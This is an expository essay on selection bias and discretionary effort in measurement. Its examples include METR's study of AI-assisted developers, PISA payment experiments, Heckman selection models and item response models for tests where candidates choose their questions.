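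But an experiment that only let people choose would have the opposite weakness. In the free-choice group, half the people enter and 60% of them cheat, so 30% of the whole group cheats. A firm couldn't tell from this figure that assigning the task to everyone would raise the rate to 40%. The mixed design measures both rates, and running it with and without the warning would show whose behaviour the warning changes. Houdek recommends comparing effects under assignment with effects under free choice.

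The mixed design only partly solves the problem, because the 30% depends on the alternatives the experimenter offered. If the honest task had paid more, fewer people would have chosen the task that allowed cheating, and those who still did might have been more inclined to cheat. To apply the result, an employer needs an experiment whose options resemble the real ones in pay, effort and risk of detection. The 40% doesn't depend on the alternatives, but it too applies only to the kind of task the experimenter assigned.

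### When subjects choose which tasks enter the trial

Selection can still occur in a properly randomised experiment if subjects decide what to submit for randomisation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of whether AI tools speed up experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The developers described tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

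In METR's first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer). A second study began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them unaided.

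Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five would take 8 hours each and five would take 2 hours each, cutting her total from 100 hours to 50, a saving of 50%. If she submits all five of the tasks that AI shortens least but only one of the others, the submitted tasks would take 60 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of 30%. Random assignment gives the right answer for the six tasks she submitted but understates the saving across all ten.

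Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. This is a worse problem than holding tasks back, because it makes the two groups of tasks differ after randomisation. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long ones, the average time for tasks finished without AI would be too low, and the benefit of AI would look smaller than it is.

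METR believes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, but calls the data only very weak evidence of its size. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some from taking part or from submitting tasks they would dislike doing unaided. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, and these errors could make the estimated speedup too high or too low. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure, to see how much selection might matter, and did not present the result as a best guess.

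METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more developers to accept working without AI. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would measure the effect of AI only on tasks that METR had picked. This would miss part of the effect, because some developers said that they now attempt different kinds of task because of AI. A third option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

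A preference-first design, which is not among METR's proposals, might keep more tasks in the trial. Developers would list all their upcoming tasks and say which ones they wanted to do with AI, and each task would have a 90% chance of being assigned as they wished. The analyst would give each task assigned against the developer's wishes nine times the weight of one assigned in line with them, so that both conditions represented the full list. A 10% chance of having to do a task without AI should deter fewer developers than a 50% chance, but the estimate would depend heavily on the few tasks assigned against their wishes.

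## Separating effort from ability and inclination

Even when an experimenter gives everyone the same opportunities, results can differ because some people try harder or work longer. *Discretionary effort* is work or care beyond what a task requires, which people can vary at will. An experimenter who ignores it may mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability, or tiredness for laziness.

Suppose three students take a test of 25 equally difficult questions. Eva can answer 80% of such questions and tries them all, so she gets 20 right. Finn can also answer 80%, but he stops after 15 questions and gets 12 right. Gita can answer only 48%, but she tries them all and also gets 12 right. Finn's score understates his *capability*, meaning what he can do when he tries, and makes him look no better than Gita. It also doesn't show why he stopped. He may dislike hard work, or he may have slept badly,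 had nothing to gain from a good score, or had to collect his sister from school.

### Paying students to try

PISA, the international test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds, has no consequences for the students who take it. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues tested whether this lowers scores more in some places than in others. They gave tenth-grade students in the US and Shanghai 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past PISA tests. Some students in each group, chosen at random, received an envelope containing $25, or a similar sum in Chinese currency, and lost $1 for each question they got wrong or left blank. The students learned about the money just before the test, so it could affect how hard they tried but not how much they had studied.

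The trial's registry entry, Gneezy (2018), lists 447 students from two US high schools and 656 from four in Shanghai. Without the money, the US students averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai students 20.5. In the 2017 version of the paper, the money added between 1.36 and 1.59 correct answers in the US. In Shanghai it added about a quarter of an answer, which chance could explain. That version included only 280 Shanghai students, but the conclusion held after the researchers repeated the experiment there in 2018.

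Most of the US gain came late in the test. Unpaid US students left many of the last questions blank, and payment raised the share of second-half questions attempted by about 10 percentage points. It also raised the share of attempted questions answered correctly by about 4 points, so students were not just guessing more.

Gneezy and colleagues calculated that a similar gain on PISA itself would equal 22 to 24 points, enough to move the US from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking. But this assumes that other countries' scores stay the same, and students there might also try harder for money. The two US schools were not a national sample, and the researchers warn that the effect may not fully carry over to PISA. Among the students they tested, the gain was only about a seventh of the gap between the unpaid US and Shanghai groups.

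The Shanghai students may have been trying their best already, but their lack of response doesn't prove it. Let m be the value a student places on each unit of effort without payment, p the payment per unit, and c(e) the cost to the student of making effort e. The student chooses e to maximise

(m + p)e − c(e)

which means working until one more unit of effort costs as much as it is worth, or m + p = c′(e). If c(e) = e³/3, the chosen effort is √(m + p). A payment of 15 then raises the effort of a student with m = 1 from 1 to 4, but raises that of a student with m = 49 only from 7 to 8. A small response is then a sign of high initial effort. But if c(e) = e²/2, the chosen effort is m + p, and the payment adds 15 units for both students. The inference therefore depends on extra effort becoming steeply harder for people who already work hard.

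A lack of response can also mean that the money was too little to matter, or that the student couldn't do better. US students with very low predicted scores attempted more questions when paid but got hardly any more right. Shanghai students scored 20.5 out of 25, so they had less room to improve, though in the 2017 version the largest gain in Shanghai was at the highest-scoring school.

### Fast answers and blank ones

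Researchers can't pay everyone who takes PISA, but they can look for signs of low effort in the records. An OECD annex on PISA 2018 describes *response-time effort*, the share of questions on which a student spent more than a minimum time, such as five seconds for a question with a short text. Stopping before the end of the test is also a sign of low effort.

In *Taking PISA Seriously* (2018), Akyol, Krishna and Wang used computer records from PISA 2015 to identify students who did not take the test seriously. They estimated what those students would have scored with full effort from their other answers and those of students with similar skills. They found that one country could rise by up to 15 places if its students took the test seriously. According to Education Week's *If Students Aren’t Trying on International Tests* (2018), Portugal would have risen from 31st to 19th or 16th, depending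 on the model, and Sweden by up to 11 places. Most countries at the very top and bottom would have moved little or not at all.

Correcting scores for low effort depends on interpreting students' behavior correctly. A student who skips a question after three seconds may not care, or may have seen at once that she couldn't answer it. Gneezy and colleagues raise this objection to studies that infer effort from fast answers, blanks or falling performance, because weaker students may show all of these even when they are trying. Their experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning students to be paid or unpaid, so the two groups were equally able on average.

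Students also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy. Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier (2021) studied this using records of how long students spent on each PISA question. They distinguished accuracy, speed and the number of questions a student answers in the time available, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Knowledge Alone Is Not Enough* (2021). In some countries students tended to work carefully and answer fewer questions, while in others they finished quickly and made more mistakes. The ranking of countries could change with the weight given to each component.

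Suppose students in country A answer 20 of 25 questions and get 18 right, while students in country B answer all 25 and get 19 right. If blanks count as wrong, B leads by 76% to 72%. If blanks are ignored, A leads by 90% to 76%. Which country's students know more depends on how many of the five blank questions A's students could have answered correctly. If they would have got more than one right, A is ahead, but the test has no data on those answers.

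Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, objects that Pohl and colleagues analysed too few countries to draw conclusions for PISA as a whole. Robitzsch also defends counting blanks as wrong. If blanks did not lower scores, a country could raise its score by telling students to skip whatever they found hard. In the PISA 2018 mathematics data, counting blanks as wrong also fitted most countries better than a model in which skipping a question is unrelated to whether the student would have answered it correctly.

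The manipulation argument is strong where countries compete for rank, but it doesn't show that a blank is evidence of ignorance in a test nobody has a reason to manipulate. In The Educator's *Why we shouldn't write off PISA*, Ulitzsch, Pohl and von Davier suggest reporting test-taking behaviour alongside performance, because effort and time management may also matter for later education. Readers could then choose the measure they need. A school deciding whether to teach fractions again needs to know what its students can do, whereas an employer hiring for dull, unsupervised work may care more about how much applicants do when nothing depends on it.

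### Randomising the order of questions

A student whose answers get worse during a test may be tiring, or the later questions may be harder. Randomizing the question order separates these explanations, because some students see a given question early and others see it late.

Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, applied this method to the records of 15 million Brazilian students who took the national university admission exam. The exam has 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay, and lasts ten hours over two days. Each day, students receive at random one of four booklets that order the same questions differently within each subject. Students were 7.1 percentage points less likely to answer a given question correctly at the end of the day than at the beginning, a large fall given that they answered only 34.3% correctly on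 average.

Reyes calls the ability to sustain performance *cognitive endurance*, and measured it by how steeply each student's performance declined from one question to the next, after adjusting for difficulty. Subtracting the part of the score due to endurance leaves an estimate of ability without fatigue. Two students with the same score can differ in both components. One might start at 60% correct and fall steadily to 40%, while another stays at 50% throughout. On an exam half as long, the first would average 55% and the second 50%.

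Reyes then linked the exam records to data on earnings. Among students with the same estimated ability and similar backgrounds, those with endurance one standard deviation higher earned 5.4% more early in their careers. The corresponding figure for ability was 15.4%. Each student took only one booklet a day, so the individual endurance scores contain a lot of random error, which tends to weaken their measured relationship with wages. After a correction for this error, the wage difference predicted by endurance was about 70% as large as that predicted by ability. These associations don't show that training someone's endurance would raise their pay.

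The findings show that endurance isn't just noise to remove from a test. But a longer exam gives it more weight, and students from poorer families had less endurance than richer students of the same ability. Reyes calculated that halving the exam would reduce the score gaps between rich and poor students by 26% to 29%. A shorter exam could also predict later outcomes better, because differences at the end of a long exam partly reflect random effects of fatigue.

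Admission depends on this exam, so students have good reason to try throughout. Low motivation is therefore less likely to cause the decline here than in PISA, though Reyes accepts that the endurance measure probably includes some motivation and grit. In the US experiment, paying students recovered many of the late answers, which suggests that unwillingness explains more of the decline there.

A decline is also not necessarily a general trait of the people tested. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* reports that students in 35 countries scored on average more than 10 points lower in reading if they took it in the second hour instead of the first. If this measured how well a country's students sustain effort, countries with large declines in reading should also have had large declines in mathematics and science, but the correlation between subjects was weak. The preceding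 test may also matter, since a hard hour of mathematics could affect students' reading afterwards.

Even where fatigue exists, it may not explain a change in scores over time. Reading scores fell between 2018 and 2025, but in most places the fall was no smaller among students who took reading first. Scores also fell by similar amounts in countries with more fatigue in 2025 and countries with less.

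### The same contract but different hours

Outside tests, people often vary their effort by working more or fewer hours. Bolotnyy and Emanuel (2022), in *Why Do Women Earn Less than Men?*, studied this among full-time bus and train operators at the public transit authority in Boston. A union contract set the same pay scale for men and women, and operators chose routes, schedules and overtime in order of seniority. Managers had little discretion, and pay did not depend on performance. Women still earned 89% as much per week as men.

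The 2021 version of the paper attributes the gap to hours. Each week, men worked 1.5 more hours of overtime than women and took 1.3 fewer hours of unpaid leave. Overtime paid one and a half times the normal wage, so the extra overtime was worth 2.25 hours of normal pay. Together, the two differences came to about 3.5 hours of normal pay a week, nearly two thirds of it from overtime.

The amount of overtime women took depended heavily on how much notice they had, so their lower total doesn't show that they had the same options as men and preferred to work less. Men worked almost twice as much overtime as women when it came up the day before or the same day, but only 7% more when operators could sign up for it three months ahead. Unmarried women with dependants worked about 60% less short-notice overtime than men, but only 6% less of the overtime planned in advance.

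Three months' notice removed most of the difference in hours between men and women, which shouldn't have happened if women simply wanted fewer hours. An operator who has to find childcare by this afternoon doesn't have the same option as a colleague who only has to cancel a football game, even though the contract offers them the same shift and her time card records only that she didn't take it.

Constraints probably don't explain everything either. The earnings gap was still 10% among operators without dependants, and some people prefer predictable hours even when nobody depends on them. Everyone in the study had also taken a job that required them to be available around the clock, so people with the tightest constraints may never have applied. Bolotnyy and Emanuel suggest that the differences in flexibility could be larger in the general population.

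Men and women both took more unpaid leave when they faced undesirable shifts, such as weekends and holidays, but men worked enough overtime in the same weeks to replace the lost wages. Unpaid leave was therefore not a straightforward sign of low effort. These men would seem to be working less if only their leave were counted, and unusually keen if only their overtime were.

In March 2016 the authority made this kind of leave harder to get, and in July 2017 it began paying overtime only after 40 hours in a week rather than 8 in a day. The earnings gap fell from 12% to 9% after the first change and to 6% after the second. But operators who had relied on the leave took more unexcused absences instead, at the risk of suspension or dismissal. They evidently still wanted control over their hours, so the narrower gap doesn't show that men's and women's preferences had become more alike.

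An investigator who wants to separate preference from constraint therefore has to change the constraint. The transit authority could randomly vary how much notice it gives for extra shifts, or pay for emergency childcare for workers at some garages but not others. If women's overtime rose to match men's, that would be good evidence that they had turned shifts down because they lacked notice or childcare. If a gap remained, other constraints could still be responsible.

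### Choosing the order of jobs

Workers with the same tasks and hours may still choose which task to do first. Earlier studies found that hospital staff who started with easy cases completed less work, after adjusting for difficulty, and that radiologists who departed from the assigned order were slower. These choices could reduce productivity, or less effective workers could be more likely to make them.

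In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) tested these explanations with about 600 online workers in six groups. The workers filled simulated grocery orders of one to ten items, and new orders arrived as they worked. Everyone had to finish every order, so nobody could improve their record by leaving the hard ones undone. Some groups could choose their own sequence, while others had to do either the easiest or the oldest order first.

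The easy orders that workers chose to take out of turn contained more errors. But this relationship disappeared when Kagan compared orders handled by the same worker. The people who picked easy orders made more errors whatever they were working on. They also tended to be more willing to take risks.

Requiring workers to do easy orders first reduced the error rate by about 30%, compared with either letting them choose or requiring them to do the oldest orders first. Weaker workers gained the most, perhaps because the difficulty increased gradually. A manager who saw only the records of workers with free choice might have banned a practice that improves accuracy when everyone follows it. The benefit may not extend to hospitals, where staff have to spend time finding out which cases are easy, whereas Kagan's workers could see the size of each order.

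The experiment also shows how a short observation can overestimate someone's usual effort if it is made just as new work arrives. Workers completed orders about 20% faster just after a new one arrived. But hiding the queue from another group left their overall speed and accuracy almost unchanged, so the bursts were probably offset by slower work at quieter times.

### Checking whether effort affects a measure

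Announcing a small payment just before a test is an inexpensive way to check how much effort affects scores. If the payment changes scores by about as much as two groups' scores differ, that difference is weak evidence about ability. The investigator should offer the payment to a random subset of each group, because the groups may respond differently, as the US and Shanghai students did.

Performance that declines within a session is another warning sign if the order of tasks is random. To find out whether people are unwilling or exhausted, the investigator can randomly assign payment and see whether it removes the decline. If it does, they could have kept going. If it doesn't, they may be exhausted, or the payment may be too small.

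A ranking may also change when everyone has to spend the same amount of time. Suppose Hana checks 20 expense claims in one hour and finds 14 errors, while Ivan spends three hours on the same claims and finds 17. If Hana finds 18 when she also spends three hours, Ivan's lead came from the extra time rather than greater skill. Evaluators can run the same check on AI agents by fixing how much text they may produce or how many actions they may take.

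It is better to test people at several time limits and report all the results, because a short limit rewards speed and a long one rewards patience. Hana might rank above Ivan with a one-hour limit and below him with a three-hour limit. These results still don't measure Ivan's willingness to spend three hours when nobody makes him. A firm that lets its clerks work at their own pace will want to measure that too.

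## Modelling the choice of tasks

Sometimes people have already chosen their own tasks and nobody can test them again. The investigator then has to work out from the existing record how they would have done on the tasks they left. Suppose a firm offers Kira 100 bookkeeping problems, and she attempts 60 and solves 45. Her score on the problems she attempted is 75%. If the firm wants to know how much she gets done when she is free to choose, the answer is 45 problems and needs no adjustment. If it wants to know how many of the 100 she could solve, the record can't settle the question, because it contains nothing about the other 40. (An AI model that declines some of its tasks leaves the same kind of gap.)

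If Kira had attempted the 40 tasks she skipped, her score would have been between 45%, if she failed them all, and 85%, if she solved them all. These bounds hold whatever her reasons for skipping, including lack of effort. The range is as wide as the share of tasks skipped, so it would have been only 5 points if she had attempted 95 of the 100 tasks.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If Kira chose the problems that suited her best, she would have solved at most 75% of the other 40, which lowers the upper bound from 85% to 75%. If each problem has five possible answers and she would at least have guessed, she would have got about 8 of those 40 right, which raises the lower bound to about 53%. A reader who doubts either assumption can return to the wider bound.

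If Leo attempts all 100 problems and solves 70, Kira could match him only by solving 25 of the 40 she skipped. Someone who knows the problems can judge without a statistical model whether that is plausible.

### One equation for success and one for choice

To get a single figure instead of a range, the analyst has to model why people attempt some tasks and skip others. Many such models build on the *Rasch model*, the simplest in item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018), in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, give the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b as

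P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

This is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A second equation of the same form can describe the choice:

P(attempt) = e^(γ − d) / (1 + e^(γ − d))

Here γ is the person's readiness to attempt tasks, and d is how strongly a task puts people off. The analyst usually assumes θ and γ are jointly normal across people, with correlation ρ.

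A simplified example shows why ρ matters. Suppose half of all candidates are strong and solve 80% of a certain kind of task, and the other half are weak and solve 40%. Mira attempts one such task and solves it. If strong and weak candidates are equally willing to attempt it, only her success is evidence about her ability. Strong candidates succeed twice as often, so she has a two in three chance of being strong, and we would expect her to solve 67% of similar tasks. Here ρ is zero, and the analyst can ignore her choice to attempt the task.

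Now suppose strong candidates attempt the task 75% of the time and weak ones 25%, which corresponds to a positive ρ. Out of 100 candidates of each kind, 60 strong and 10 weak candidates will attempt the task and solve it. Mira therefore has a six-in-seven chance of being strong, and her expected score on similar tasks is 74%. An analyst who ignored the choice would still estimate 67%. For a candidate who skipped the task, the same analyst would predict the general average of 60%, but the correct figure is 50%.

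Ignoring the choice therefore pulls both estimates too close to the average. It also makes the task look too easy, because 70% of attempts succeed, while only 60% would if everyone tried. If weaker candidates were more willing to try, ρ would be negative and these errors would go the other way.

Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when standard methods remain valid. According to Pena and colleagues, they do so only if candidates cannot tell which questions they would probably get right, and if candidates' ability is unrelated to the difficulty of the questions they choose.

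People can answer different questions without violating these conditions. An adaptive test, for example, sets harder questions after correct answers, but the recorded answers fully explain which questions each person received. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call this internal selection in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*. They call it external selection when the questions depend on separate information, such as a person's level of education, which an analyst can add to the model. A candidate's private hunch that she can answer question 4 appears in neither the recorded answers nor this separate information.

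### Heckman's model for continuous scores

For outcomes such as marks or earnings, economists often use a selection model that James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It also has two equations:

score = xβ + u
the person takes the test if zδ + v > 0

The x's are recorded characteristics that affect the score, and the z's are those that affect the choice. The terms u and v stand for everything unrecorded, and the standard version assumes that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If u has standard deviation σ and v has standard deviation 1, the average score among people who take the test is

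xβ + ρσ × φ(zδ)/Φ(zδ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at zδ and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it, which equals the probability of taking the test. The second term is the bias from selection. When ρ is zero it disappears. Otherwise it grows as fewer people take the test, because the ratio φ/Φ is about 0.29 when 84% take it and 0.80 when half do.

To estimate ρσ, the analyst needs a factor that changes whether people take the test but not how well they do on it. Suppose a firm sends a reminder about an optional accounting test to a random half of its trainees. Half of those without a reminder take the test, and they average 64 marks. Of those with a reminder, 84% take it, and they average 61.4. The average is 2.6 marks lower in the reminded group, and the inverse Mills ratio is 0.51 lower (0.29 instead of 0.80), so ρσ is about 5. The selection bias in the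 group without a reminder is then 5 × 0.80 = 4 marks, and the average for all trainees would be about 60.

Without a reminder or something similar, the model can still produce an estimate if x varies between people, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The ratio φ/Φ curves slightly as x changes, and the analyst has to attribute any matching curve in the scores to selection, though the true effect of x might itself be curved. The assumption of a normal distribution matters even with the reminder, because 16% of the reminded trainees stayed away and the model has to extrapolate to them.

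### Examinations with a choice of questions

Psychometricians have studied this problem most closely in examinations that let candidates pick their questions. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, traces the practice to an Oxford examination of 1858, whose organisers wanted to give candidates "the least occasion for subsequent complaint". An earlier version of the American Advanced Placement chemistry exam asked candidates to answer three of five questions. Offering a choice lets teachers cover different topics without disadvantaging their students, but candidates then effectively sit different exams.

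Those exams may not be equally hard. In *Problem Choice by Test Takers*, Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998) found that scores on Oregon's state assessment differed according to which of two problems students had chosen. They concluded that the scores needed *equating*, or adjusting for differences in difficulty, before anyone used them to make important decisions about students.

When exam candidates choose which questions to answer, lower scores on one question could mean that it was harder or that weaker candidates chose it. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) point out in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* that telling which requires knowing how well candidates would have answered the questions they did not choose. A natural assumption is that they would have done as well as equally able candidates who did choose them. The exam papers can't be used to test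 this, because they contain only each candidate's answers to the questions he or she chose.

Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, conclude that building choice into a test requires additional answers from an unselected sample of people who are fully motivated to do well. They consider choice unfair where the questions can't be equated. Equating also undermines one reason for offering a choice, because a candidate gains nothing by finding an easier question if scores are perfectly adjusted for difficulty. Thissen and colleagues conclude that a test can be fair and allow choice only when the choice is unnecessary.

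Later researchers tried to model the choice instead. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, added a personal term γ to the Rasch equation for the effect of choosing:

P(correct) = e^(θ + γ − b) / (1 + e^(θ + γ − b))

Someone with a high γ does better on chosen questions than her ability alone would predict, because she chooses well. In simulations, ignoring this effect compressed the estimates for the optional questions. When the researchers applied the model to a college entrance exam, they found that more able candidates generally made better choices.

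Liu and Wang (2017), in *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, kept the Rasch equation for the answers and wrote a separate one for the choice, as in the two-equation model above. Their choice equation gives a probability to each complete selection a candidate could make. Someone who answers two questions out of five, for example, can make ten different selections. If selection k has slope q and intercept p, its probability is

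P(selection k) = e^(qₖγ + pₖ) / (the sum of the same expression over all possible selections)

The slopes show which selections are typical of people with a high γ. The method is practical only for short lists. Pena and colleagues calculate that an exam in which candidates choose 20 of 50 questions would need about 94 trillion slopes and intercepts, and at least ten candidates for each.

### Choosing one question but answering both

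Researchers can collect the missing answers by asking candidates which question they prefer and then having them answer every question. They call this design *choose one, answer all*. They can analyse the data as if they had only the chosen answers, then check the result against the complete set.

Pena and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind that Wang, Wainer and Thissen ran with 225 students. In one pair, question 12 was much harder than question 11. Only 20% of students preferred question 12, and they chose badly, since they did far better on question 11. Students who preferred question 11 did better on both questions. If weaker students are also worse at recognising an easy question, it is hard to defend the assumption that equally able people would answer chosen and unchosen questions equally well. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that lowered Kira's upper bound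 to 75%, since people don't always choose the tasks that suit them best.

Candidates judge essay topics better, though not perfectly. In a study that Patterson reviews, between 61% and 92% of participants, depending on the topic, preferred the topic on which they later scored highest. A later analysis of the same data found that, in five of eight samples, candidates who scored higher on a topic were significantly more likely to have preferred it. In four of the eight, candidates who scored higher on the other topic were significantly less likely to have preferred the first. These choices therefore reflected how well candidates would do on the topics they turned down, which an ordinary exam does not measure.

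In the largest of these experiments, 513 pupils aged about 14 took a mathematics test with two compulsory questions and seven pairs of questions. Liu and Wang, in *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, report that the pupils looked at each pair, stated and explained their preference, and then answered both questions. The researchers then hid the answers to the questions that pupils had not preferred and fitted several models to the rest. The models with a choice term fitted better than the standard ones, and their estimates were closer to those from the complete data. The correlation between the choice term and mathematical ability was positive and statistically significant, so the choice could not safely be ignored. The correlation may still have been small, because a sample of 513 pupils may be large enough to detect a small one.

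Wang and Liu (2015), in *New IRT models for examinee-selected items*, used the same design with 501 fifth-graders, who had two compulsory questions and four pairs. They describe the correlation as a measure of how strong the selection effect is.

With this design, pupils who know they will have to answer both questions have less reason to choose carefully than candidates whose marks depend on the choice. If only the preferred answer counts, they also have little reason to try hard on the other one. The essay study dealt with the second problem by telling participants that both essays would be scored.

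### Choice as evidence of ability

If more able candidates choose different questions, their choices are evidence of ability even before anyone marks their answers. Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, proposed scoring a test by these choices alone. They found that this may measure proficiency as reliably as traditional marking, and it would be much cheaper. They recommended that candidates record their choices before starting to answer, so that the test would yield some information even about people who then wrote nothing.

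For example, suppose strong candidates pick the easier question in a pair 80% of the time, while weak ones can't tell which is easier and pick it half the time. Each easier pick multiplies the odds that a candidate is strong by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Six easier picks in six pairs would raise even odds to about 17 to 1.

In Culpepper and Balamuta's (2015) experiment, reported in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, people answered two questions and then chose one of them, the reverse of the usual order. The payment scheme rewarded good choices. Because everyone answered both questions, no answers were missing. The choices provided about as much information about ability as the answers did, and Culpepper and Balamuta suggest adding choices to tests to make scores more precise.

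Whether choosing an easy question suggests low or high ability depends on the setting, though. Patterson describes a school assessment in which third- and fifth-graders who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average scores. In the chemistry pair, the better students preferred the easier question. An able child may pick a hard question because it is more interesting, or an easy one to be sure of the marks. An examiner therefore has to learn what each choice indicates from people whose ability is already known. This may also change once candidates know that their choices count, since a weak candidate can copy a strong one's choices without being able to answer the questions.

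### When the models fail

The two-equation model handles people who choose according to general ability or general willingness. It works less well when someone skips a question because she knows she can't answer that particular question. Two candidates with the same θ and γ may have revised different chapters, and each will choose the questions she revised for. Their choices then depend on how they would have answered the questions they skipped, and a correlation between two personal traits can't fully account for that. According to Pena and colleagues, Wang and his co-authors acknowledge that their model, like the standard one, does not give valid results if the choices violate either of Bradlow and Thomas's conditions.

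Bradlow and Thomas simulated both violations with 5,000 candidates, 50 compulsory questions and 75 pairs. When candidates chose according to how they would have answered, the standard model made the optional questions look much too easy and the compulsory ones somewhat too easy. When they chose according to ability, hard questions looked too hard and easy ones too easy. The second simulation assumed that candidates of below-average ability picked the harder question 95% of the time. Patterson objects that weak candidates are more likely to choose almost arbitrarily, because they can't tell which question is harder. The simulations therefore show that these errors are possible, but they don't estimate what happens in real exams.

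A single θ may also be the wrong way to describe a candidate's ability. According to Patterson, Wainer and Thissen argue that candidates benefit from a choice of topics only if they know some topics better than others. A history candidate might know the American Civil War well and the civil rights movement badly. If the exam is meant to measure knowledge of both, she has two abilities, and her answer on one topic is weak evidence of how well she knows the other. The problem is smaller if the exam measures a general skill that she could show on either topic, such as building an argument from sources.

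When the tasks are essays, markers can also make scores differ between topics. One researcher whom Patterson cites found that candidates scored higher on less popular topics, and suggested that markers became frustrated and severe after reading many essays on the same topic. A model without a term for the markers would treat the popular topics as harder. *Item Response Theory Modeling for Examinee-selected Items with Rater Effect* (Liu, Qiu and Wang, 2018) therefore extends the choice models to include markers.

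If ability alone drives the choice, the analyst can avoid modelling it. Suppose a candidate answers questions 1 and 2 and gets exactly one of them right. Under the Rasch model, the probability that it was question 1 is

e^(−b₁) / (e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂))

Her ability cancels out, just as a driver's lasting skill did when we compared the same driver's crashes in two different years. Strong candidates can therefore favour certain questions without distorting the estimated difficulties. *Parameter estimation in Rasch Models for examinee-selected items* (Liu and Wang, 2017) found in simulations that methods based on this property recovered the difficulties better than traditional ones. But these methods don't help when candidates choose the questions they know they can answer, and they need pairs in which some people answered both questions.

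### What compulsory tasks add

Even a few compulsory tasks can supply information that no number of chosen tasks would. In the model of Wang and colleagues, every answer to a chosen question depends on the sum θ + γ. If all the questions are optional, a candidate who knows a lot but chooses badly can have the same sum as one who knows less but chooses well, and the two can't be distinguished from their answers alone. The answer to a compulsory question depends only on θ, because no choice is involved.

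Compulsory questions can also correct an overall shift in difficulty. Pena and colleagues simulated 1,000 candidates who each chose 20 of 50 questions and strongly favoured those they would get right. In one of these datasets, the standard model underestimated difficulty so badly that none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. Pena and colleagues' own model, which estimates difficulty partly from which questions people tend to choose together, also underestimated difficulty throughout.

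The remedy was to make everyone answer two of the questions again. If those two look 0.4 and 0.6 units harder when compulsory, the analyst adds the average, 0.5, to the estimated difficulty of all 50. Two questions were enough in the simulation, but the method assumes that choice shifted the estimated difficulty of every question by about the same amount. It would be safer to use more compulsory questions in a real exam, where some topics attract well-prepared candidates more than others do.

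For a single person, a few compulsory tasks can replace the model. Suppose the firm gets Kira to attempt 10 of the 40 problems she skipped, drawn at random, and she solves 3. The best estimate is that she would solve 12 of the 40, which would make her score on all 100 problems 57%. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 69%, compared with the original bounds of 45% and 85%, and narrowly excludes Leo's 70%. This method works only if she tries as hard on the assigned problems as on the ones she picked. The draw also has to be random, because a manager who picked the 10 most interesting problems would replace Kira's selection with their own.

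### Reporting how much the correlation matters

When nobody can assign compulsory tasks, the estimate of ρ may depend mostly on the assumed distribution. An analyst can then fix ρ at several values, recalculate the result for each, and publish all of them. Suppose the firm with the optional accounting test had sent no reminders, so that it knew only that half its trainees took the test and averaged 64. At a second firm, 84% took it and averaged 62. If scores at both firms have a standard deviation of 10 among all trainees, Heckman's formula gives these averages for everyone:

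| Assumed correlation | First firm | Second firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 66.0 | 62.7 | +3.3 |
| 0 | 64.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.25 | 62.0 | 61.3 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 60.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 58.0 | 59.8 | −1.8 |

The first firm's trainees are better if ρ is below about 0.39 and worse if it is above. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting a single corrected average because it shows which correlations would reverse the ranking. The analyst should choose the range of correlations before seeing the results, and also try different values for the two firms, because their trainees might skip the test for different reasons. Trainees at one firm might expect to fail, while those at the other might be too busy that week.

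Evidence from other studies can make some values more plausible than others. The best guide would be a choose-one-answer-all study in which the people, the tasks and the consequences of choosing were all similar. The mathematics experiments suggest a positive correlation for schoolchildren choosing between two short questions, but they don't show what it would be for trainees deciding whether to take a test at all.

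## Comparing AI agents that do different amounts of work

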